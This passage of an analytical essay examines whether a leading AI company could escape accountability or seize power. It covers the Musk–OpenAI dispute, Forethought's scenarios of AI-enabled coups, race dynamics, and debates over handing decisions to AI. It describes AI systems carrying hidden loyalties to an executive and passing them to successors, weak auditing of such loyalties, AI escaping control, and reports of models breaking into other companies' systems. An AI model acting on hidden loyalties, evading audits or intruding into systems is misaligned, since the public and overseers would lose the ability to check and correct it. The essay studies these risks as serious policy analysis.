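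Musk, by contrast, testified that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as new investors came in, and that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He thought they really wanted a for-profit company in which they would own as much as possible. The jury did not decide who was right because it found that Musk had sued too late, as Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports.

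Everyone who testified had a large interest in the result. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by then, and Musk owned a competitor. The emails are better evidence because they date from before the lawsuit. Many of them came out through the lawsuit, and OpenAI published others. They support Musk in that he did write that his control would change quickly, but nothing in his plan guaranteed that it would, and this more important point supports the others.

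The people who refused Musk had mixed motives. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by turning it into a company without him. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the founders had refused to "turn the keys over to any one person", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That description is flattering, but a refusal can check someone's power even if the people refusing want something for themselves.

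Sutskever's doubts about Altman returned. He testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had long discussed removing Altman and had written a 52-page document. In November 2023 he helped to fire Altman. He then supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien report. The company's survival had become a reason to reverse the firing, much as he and Brockman had predicted in 2017.

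### When a leader no longer needs other people

Musk failed to get control because he needed the work of people who said no. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen once a leader no longer needs such people. The report, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

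Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, stall or leak information. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems did these jobs, a ruler would not have to win anyone over. Strikes would also lose their force, and a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped them take power.

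The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The systems would have to surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and be able to control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such systems, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

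Forethought names three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

Open loyalty could come about through ordinary management. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues successfully that this would harm productivity. These are normal business decisions, but they remove the engineers who might have objected to an order. The same could happen in an army if a head of state, as commander-in-chief, insisted that military AI systems obey presidential orders, and nobody specified what the systems should do if an order was illegal.

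An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while serving one person. Forethought thinks this person would most likely be an executive at a leading developer, especially once AI does most of the development work and few employees remain to notice. The systems might then pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which could end up in government or the armed forces. Researchers have trained models to deceive their users, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection may improve as fast as concealment, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking, and less access to its models and training data.

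One company, or a few people within it, could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to compete, and the first to automate its own research might widen its lead over the rest. Inside that company, a chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model, arguing that monitoring slows down the work. If AI had replaced most of the researchers, almost nobody else would need access. The few people with access could also hide how capable their systems were. Forethought noted that no rule at the time required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally.

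In the scenario that best fits a company, a developer automates its own research and then much other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. At the start the company is merely very successful, and the government does nothing until the company is strong enough to resist. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive uses the factories to make weapons and overthrows the government.

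Forethought has no past case of an AI-enabled coup to base this scenario on. But some of the same changes could free a company from outside checks without anyone attempting a coup. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company that keeps its best model for its own use, employs 800 researchers. If it hides something dangerous, any of them might tell a regulator or a journalist. If AI then replaces all but ten of them, and those ten own a large share of the company, outsiders lose their best chance of finding out, and this could happen without Larkfield breaking any law.

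Handing the technology to a government, as in Brockman's path to a "Government project", would not remove the danger and could move it from a company to a state. Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A single national project would also leave no independent developer with the expertise to check the project's models for hidden loyalties. To spread power more widely, Forethought recommends that outside auditors have deep access, that different teams control different stages of development, that several bodies oversee dangerous capabilities, and that less dangerous capabilities go to the public.

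A determined leader could abolish some of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, because many people who would take power if it were easy to get would not go to great lengths for it. Sutskever and Brockman had reasoned similarly about Musk.

### Why the case for racing is also a case against it

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, examines the case for a race to superintelligence between states, mainly the United States and China. Those who want the United States to race argue that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but contend that what else follows from them counts against racing.

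One consequence is a risk of war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres first, or to steal the technology and keep pace. Another is a greater danger of losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would probably also have improved very suddenly, since rivals could match a slower improvement, and that would leave less time to work out how to control it.

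If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the "one company, project leader, or part of the US national security establishment" controlling it could probably overpower domestic opponents too. A country that raced to defend democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people, who would have built the system quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than hold back alone. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and only 1 if both race. But it is hard for each side to trust that the other will hold back. A government might put the chance of losing control of its own AI at 10% and the chance that its rival will build one at 20%. If it considered the two outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead. Katzke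 and Futerman therefore want a treaty whose members can verify that nobody is cheating.

The argument about power at home also applies to companies. If a company says it must win because AGI would make its rival dangerously powerful, then winning would make the company dangerously powerful too. If it replies that courts and competitors would keep it in check, they should also be able to restrain its rival, which makes winning less urgent. The company can answer this objection only by showing that it would accept limits its rival would not, which is difficult to show before it has the power.

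The argument does not apply to every reason for building AGI. Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need access to frontier models does not depend on the winner taking everything, and neither does a wish to make money. The argument also does not show that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if AI improved gradually, other states could probably keep up.

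### What everyone else would have to do

The argument shows that the leading company could escape accountability, but it is much harder to show that it probably would. If each of the five steps at the start had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The steps may not be independent, as this calculation assumes, since a company with a long lead would also find secrecy easier, but the whole sequence could still be unlikely even if each step is plausible.

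The company could escape accountability without acting in bad faith, but only if nearly everyone else were passive. Rivals would have to fall behind without poaching staff or finding another route to the same capability. Employees would have to stay quiet while the company replaced them. Chipmakers, electricity suppliers and banks would have to keep serving a company that was becoming impossible for anyone to control, and a government would have to choose not to interfere with its data centres. Perhaps for years, the company would need most of these people more than they needed it. Two of OpenAI's founders stopped Musk without the backing of a law or a regulator.

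But people who care about an outcome may still fail to object. Sutskever and Brockman nearly signed the proposed terms. They wrote that they had kept quiet because they feared harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners, and because they thought their own shares were good enough. Investors and employees of a leading company would have similar reasons to go along with it, and a government whose army relied on its models would have stronger ones. OpenAI lost its largest donor by refusing Musk in 2017, and a country could lose far more by refusing a company that ran its air defences. Sutskever and Brockman had also seen the proposed terms, whereas employees and officials might never hear of a company's plan and so could not object to it.

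## The case that a leading company would still be held in check

Those who think a leading AI company would stay under control start from the fact that others can stop it without knowing what it is planning. It relies on chips and electricity from other firms, and much of the money it spends on them comes from investors. Any of these suppliers or investors can refuse to deal with it for ordinary commercial reasons. The company has no soldiers, and the police of the country it works in can enter its offices. Proponents of this view add that a government would notice a company growing dangerously strong long before the company could resist.

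The company would also start far from dominance. *Extreme power concentration*, a page by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

### What a company needs from other people

Very few firms supply AI chips. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Google is in a stronger position than most developers because it owns data centres and designs chips, so a supplier would find it harder to restrain Google than Anthropic or OpenAI.

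Anthropic depends on its rivals for part of its computing capacity. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors, and the first three also provide it with computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes its two largest computing deals, one for up to a million of Google's own chips and one with Amazon worth nearly $100 billion. A smaller agreement with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. Google and SpaceX both develop models that compete with Claude.

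A supplier's threat to leave matters less when the company has other suppliers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has deliberately spread its computing across several providers. But the analyst warns that a contract for capacity is not the same as a data centre with power and permits. Opposition to data centres has become an election issue in the United States, and a town can delay a project by refusing a permit, even if every supplier supports it.

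Customers and staff can also hold a leading company in check by leaving. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June, with more than 1,000 customers on contracts worth over $1 million a year. If Anthropic kept its best model for itself, these customers could move to a rival whose model was better than the ones Anthropic still sold. Its staff could leave too. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, an average of about $82 million each. Most of them could afford to resign on principle, but they may also be reluctant to say anything that would hurt the share price.

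Selling shares to the public brings some outside scrutiny. Anthropic had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, before it could sell shares to the public. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, but they are less likely to complain about a lead that no competitor can close.

AI companies' allies have not found it easy to buy political protection either. Leading the Future, a campaign group that aimed to discourage AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group declared no new donations in the last quarter before the November elections, while groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of funding.

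### Where the 8% comes from

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that, or roughly a third.

More than half of the 23% involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. The author thinks a company acting alone is less likely to succeed, mainly because its own government could spot the threat and would be strong enough to stop it.

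All these figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and somebody solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding would put the company-only risk at 4%, plus whatever risk remained if at least one of them failed. That added risk could be large, because if superintelligence arrives and alignment is unsolved, the AI itself might take control, a possibility the 23% doesn't include. Solving alignment would also make it easier for a small group to take power, because their AI would obey them.

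The numbers are rough, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. nonplus describes the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, but it doesn't supply new evidence. Small differences between guesses also grow when the guesses are multiplied together. Suppose a company had to overcome three obstacles, and a forecaster thought its chance of overcoming each was between 40% and 60%. Its chance of overcoming all three would be between about 6% and 22%. The difference between estimates of 8% and 4%, or 8% and 15%, therefore means little.

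Companies rank below heads of government because a head of government already commands an army and a police force, while a chief executive would first have to overcome them. This reasoning is more useful than the figures because readers can judge it for themselves.

### Why better AI might not bring power quickly

The world might change slowly even if a company had a superb model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

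Kapoor and colleagues chart people's views of AI by how seriously they take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same place, because they too concentrate on how capable the models are. People with the opposite scores treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work on that basis.

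Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by using more computer simulations. Two of them had made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species.

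If these researchers are right, a company is less likely to be able to dominate the world, although they do not forecast this themselves. A company with brilliant designs would still have to build factories, obtain approvals and persuade people to buy things, which would give others time to react. The researchers also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and open-weight models are already only months behind the best, so a leader's opponents would have good AI of their own. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had frontier agents attempt some, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against a sudden leap by the leading company, although the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

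The argument that a leading company would still be held in check is weaker for a company trying to escape control than for one trying to cure cancer. Clinical trials slow a drug company because it obeys the law. Breaking into computers or persuading officials requires no licence, and a developer can reorganise its own research around AI much faster than a country can reorganise its hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues also say that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, which is a weaker claim than saying that institutions will cope.

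### Checks that run out

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra accepts that the leading companies are close together now. But in *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could make other companies' models useless as a defence against the leader's. People would then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", and the police and the army would depend on the company they were supposed to restrain.

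A government in that position would keep its legal powers but might not dare to use them, because shutting down the company could disable the government's own defences. Western governments already rely increasingly on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities, according to a report described in Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*. Alternatively, the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks this could plausibly threaten even the American military, but only if progress were very fast.

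Rose Hadshar of Forethought told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its current level. But she expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. A small group would then no longer need other people's cooperation and could more easily turn money into work. That is harder at present because workers have particular skills and refuse some jobs, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. A rich company with enough computing power could copy an AI worker as often as it liked.

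This would weaken the staff's hold on the company but might strengthen the chipmakers', since a company that replaces people with AI needs more chips. The checks would probably give way at different times and for different reasons:

| Who can refuse | What could end their hold on the company |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | AI does their work |
| Customers | No rival sells anything comparable, or the company earns more by using its model than by selling access |
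| Investors | The company can pay for its own growth |
| Power suppliers and local authorities | The company builds its own power stations, or a national government overrides local objections |
| Chipmakers and cloud providers | The company makes its own chips, or buys so much that suppliers cannot afford to lose it |
| The government | It depends on the company for its defence, or takes the company's side |

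The company would probably need chipmakers the longest. A chip factory takes years to build, and even a good chip design needs specialised machines to produce it. But chipmakers could only hold the company in check if they were willing to withhold chips, and the leading AI company might be their best customer. Hadshar expects a company seeking power to rely less on robot armies than on deals that give other people something they want. Each supplier could profit from its own deal while the company became harder for any of them to refuse.

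Existing checks may also be too slow. Qureshi quotes Hadshar, who doubts that checks and balances which "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. A competition case can take years, and a company might improve its models several times before the first hearing. Hadshar also worries that people will not understand what is happening, either because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. The sceptics are surely right that a government could stop a company it recognised as a threat in time, but their assumption that it would recognise the threat in time is less convincing.

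Cotra proposes two ways to keep the checks in place. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that the leader could not keep its best AI to itself. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify both. Keeping several companies at the same level would help too, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. Any of these measures would be much easier to impose while a company still needed its suppliers and its government.

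### When the government is on the company's side

The government is the strongest check on a company, and an alliance between them could disable several other checks at once. A head of government who wanted a company's AI could get the company permits, put pressure on its suppliers and drop legal cases against it. In return, the company could supply AI systems loyal to that person. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a head of state with such systems can cancel an election.

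Courts, legislatures and local governments could still resist. In the United States, the president does not have sole power to prosecute companies, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But a national government may have its own reasons to let companies regulate themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how company heads and President Trump signed a "morally binding" text in September that left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. This is very far from a joint seizure of power, but it shows that a government can know about a risk and choose not to police it.

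A government might also take over the company. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The executive branch could then control which models were released and what values developers trained into them. This supports the sceptics' view that a leading company would be held in check, but the public might have no more control over the technology than before.

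### How reassuring 8% is

An 8% chance, about one in twelve, is high for something that might be impossible to undo. The figure also excludes cases where the head of a company takes control together with a head of government, which nonplus counts under a different route, one of the two largest. An estimate of the chance that a company leader ends up among the few people in charge would have to include that route too.

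The threshold of 25 people excludes other important outcomes. The 23% does not cover a future in which the several hundred senior staff and shareholders of one company share control. It also does not cover a case where no outsider could stop Larkfield, the invented company that keeps its best model for its own use, but Larkfield had no wish to run the world. The milder of Hadshar's scenarios is excluded too, because a fairly broad set of organisations holds power, and elections continue but don't matter very much. Escaping outside accountability takes much less than controlling the future, so it is probably a good deal more likely than 8%, although nonplus was not trying to estimate it.

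The estimate is as low as 8% mainly because nonplus expects a government to notice a company becoming too powerful and step in. If officials took the figure as a reason to leave the leading company alone, the risk would be higher.

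## What company leaders say should happen after AGI

A government deciding how closely to watch a leading AI company might start with what its leaders say they want. In 2026 both Altman and Amodei said publicly that AI should answer to democratic processes. Taken at face value, this means neither intends to decide the outcome himself. But they have said much less about which processes they mean, and some of their other remarks imply that the decision would fall to a single company, a group of states or the AI systems themselves.

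Most of these remarks come from public essays, posts and interviews, but two of the most quoted were internal. Altman's description of three "endgames" for AI leaked from a staff meeting, and an Anthropic slide about a "god in a box" became public through a lawsuit.

### The three endgames

In mid-October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this the following week, citing people familiar with his remarks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had recently broken into the systems of other companies or of their own developers. Altman admitted to staff that there were very few workable ways to set a "speed limit" on AI, according to *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 新智元.

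One proposal was an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks countries' nuclear facilities. It would enforce common safety standards on frontier developers. Two people said that Altman seemed to prefer this option, which he had already supported in public. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever called for an authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, demand audits and limit how widely the developer deployed its models. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory before an international agency existed.

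Several companies would keep building AI under an inspectorate, but outsiders could stop any one of them. This arrangement would therefore pass the hardest test of accountability, but it would be difficult to set up. 龙 points out in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that every country with a frontier developer would have to take part. A country that expected to win the race would have the least reason to join.

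Another proposal was to merge the leading laboratories. Altman called this the "Demis plan" because, about ten years ago, Demis Hassabis suggested an AI institution modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European countries built together. In Altman's version, the largest AI companies would become one organisation, or do their research through one, and it would supply new models to the countries that worked with it. Hassabis has recently proposed something much more limited, an industry body like FINRA, through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves.

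A merger would end the race, because no developer would fall behind by slowing down. But a single organisation would decide when to release the most capable models, which countries received them and when to stop. Whether anyone could overrule it would depend on who appointed its managers. Governments might own it jointly, as they own CERN, or the merged companies might stay in charge and treat governments as customers.

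Altman called the remaining endgame the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the idea of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky argued in a June 2022 essay that the first developer of very powerful AI would need to do more than be careful, because somebody else could build a similar system six months or three years later and destroy the world with it. The first developer would therefore have to use its own AI to stop everyone else. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI, by sending out tiny machines to find them. He offered this as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be before its owner could prevent others from building a dangerous one, and wrote that he was not recommending it.

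In Altman's version, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement uses wealth instead of tiny machines. It becomes so rich that it can deprive every other developer of computing power, or, as he put it, it "melts everyone else's GPUs". Presumably it could start by buying up the supply of advanced chips. A government might be slower to recognise this than an attack on data centres, because the purchases would look like ordinary business for much longer.

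Altman rejected the idea. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He told staff that he had included it only for completeness, but some of them took the name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has links to some of its leading figures. A chief executive gives up nothing by condemning a plan he associates with a competitor, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it achieved recursive self-improvement first.

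He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. The inspectorate and the merger would both need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and until they did, OpenAI would keep racing. This is consistent with wanting an inspectorate, since a company that falls behind may have little say in how governments design one. But the race leads towards recursive self-improvement, where the "Eliezer plan" begins, and OpenAI is trying to automate AI research as fast as it can. If no agreement comes in time, the world would have to rely on the restraint of whichever company reached recursive self-improvement first to avoid the endgame Altman calls terrible.

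### A lead for the democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a plan that would leave the most important decisions to a group of states. Under what he called an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and offer to share the benefits with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support. Mateusz quotes the plan's main points in a critique for the research group Convergence Analysis.

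Amodei did not use the term "decisive strategic advantage", but Mateusz argues that he was describing the same thing. That may overstate it, because a coalition that has to reward other countries for their support cannot simply impose its will on them. Still, Amodei proposed that elected governments, rather than Anthropic, should get far enough ahead to shape the world's future.

The plan gives a company less authority than the "Eliezer plan" does, but the company might have at least as much power, because the coalition would need somebody to build the AI and would then depend on that developer for its military superiority. People in countries outside the coalition would have no vote on what it did. A critic whom Mateusz quotes objects that China would respond with the same strategy, and that both sides would then neglect safety in a "suicide race" that even the winner would not survive.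 Amodei has since partly addressed this concern by proposing that the United States seek an understanding with China.

### Leaving it to the public

In his public statements, Altman mostly says that people in general should decide what happens after AGI. In the 2023 proposal for an inspectorate, he and his co-authors wanted the world's population to set the "bounds and defaults for AI systems" democratically, but said they did not yet know how to design a way to do this. In June 2026 OpenAI said it did not want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals".

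In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, Altman said he feared that AI might escape human control, but also that this fear could lead to a few people controlling AI. He said some people become so nervous about the danger that they "feel a need to protect the world" and want to trade a lot of liberty for safety. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes these remarks as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly.

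The argument is a good one, whoever it was aimed at. Somebody has to impose the precautions, and people may be willing to give them more authority the greater the danger seems. But the argument also applies to Altman, who had written in April that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The inspectorate he seemed to favour in October would also restrict what companies and their customers could do. He and Amodei may disagree more about how much liberty to trade for safety, and who should make that trade, than about whether to make it.

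His fullest statement came on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay he wrote with Brockman. They say AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they give as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also write that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power", which counts against merging the laboratories.

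They propose two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the earliest threshold on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

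As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh, because a limit that rises over time can still restrain a company if someone else decides when to raise it. But Altman and Brockman do not say who would decide. They say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though three and a half years earlier Altman admitted that OpenAI did not know how to let people around the world make such decisions.

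The essay's title also does not specify which people should remain in control. People would still control the future if five executives directed a superintelligence, as they would have under the five-man board that Altman proposed in 2015. His other remarks make clear that he no longer wants such a small group in control, but keeping control away from machines would not by itself prevent that.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

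In November 2026 the leaders argued publicly about whether AI itself should make some of society's decisions. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that, according to anonymous sources, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in litigation, that described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

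An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had supported human control of AI in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic once described the company's ambitions this way, but not that its leaders adopted them. The phrase is also ambiguous about who would be in charge. It could mean that the AI would decide, but a god in a box presumably has someone who controls the box, and in a company's own product plan that would most obviously be the company.

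Amodei's own remarks are better evidence of what he thinks. Mills collected several in which he had suggested leaving particular decisions to AI:

| Date and setting | What AI might decide | Amodei's words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Who gets what, in one possible future economy | "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans" |
| November 2024, podcast interview | How to run scientific research | "they'll be ordering humans" |
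| February 2026, New York Times interview | "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | "we really want to turn it over" |
| February 2026, CBS interview | When to use force, if adversaries deploy fully autonomous weapons first | "needed for the defense of democracy" |

These remarks do not describe a plan for AI to rule. Amodei presented the economy as only one possibility, and wrote that the AI systems might derive their judgements from human values. He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where AI would make better decisions. People who favour handing over some decisions often cite self-driving cars. If the cars prove much safer than human drivers, it seems reasonable for people to drive far less, and few would call that giving up free will.

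Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He saw the case against government by AI as the same as the case against autocracy.

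He distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs with less supervision, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that he wanted to draw the line at recursive self-improvement, which might need limits. He repeated that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

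This distinction works well for cars, because a legislature that changes its mind can ban them from the roads. It is less clear for some of the decisions in the table. An AI that decided what people received for their work would be governing them in an important way, whatever its formal status. Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. It also reports that Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September, so the company was already delegating much of the work closest to the limit he proposed.

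### What his rivals say, and what they offer instead

Altman had opposed a handover earlier that month, writing on X that OpenAI was against any future in which people only performed tasks that AI systems chose to reward (O'Shei, 2026, *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*). That future closely resembles the economy Amodei had described in 2024. On 18 November, Altman told the New York Times that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", and that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, 2026, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

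Musk, who is more pessimistic, recently repeated his long-held belief that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". This is a prediction, not a recommendation, and he also supports connecting brains to computers so that people can keep up. If his prediction is right, it may not matter much which leader has the best intentions.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks such predictions are part of the problem. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and labelled as his personal view, discusses the industry's assumption that AI will come to run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told the audience the assumption "is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agreed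 it was good.

Ball argued that believers in the silent consensus had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. If they had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far higher unemployment than there is now. Their timing was wrong, but the displacement could still happen. Ball accepts that he could be mistaken. If companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, he said, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window". In that case, a handover could happen without anyone choosing it. Each firm would delegate a little more to AI to keep up with its competitors, and the combined effect might be one that almost none of them wanted.

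O'Shei thinks this has already started. Software developers are free to refuse AI coding tools, he writes, but colleagues who use them will outperform them and take their promotions. He finds it inconsistent for Altman to call human agency precious while encouraging people to use OpenAI's products as much as possible. Amodei made a similar complaint about his competitors. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he accused them of "vibes-based" positioning and said they repeated slogans about human control while selling products that automated tasks much as Anthropic's did. Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, agreed, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

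Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that none of the laboratories has a good alternative to a handover. He argues that most of their leaders know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution, so they talk about doing "something democratic" and hope to work out the details later, perhaps with the help of wiser AI. He also discusses a more concrete suggestion from the researcher Boaz Barak, which is to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep any dangerous ones too weak to do serious harm. But Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. His approach also depends on limiting how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak has no good way to do this. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

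A company might also keep control of decisions that are handed to its AI, unless outsiders could inspect and change the AI's values. Suppose that a country let Claude decide which patients should receive a scarce treatment. How Claude weighed age, need and the chance of recovery would depend on how Anthropic had trained it, and Anthropic could change those judgements with its next model. Voters could find it harder to object than if a minister had made the decision, because no official would have chosen the result.

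### What a remark can prove

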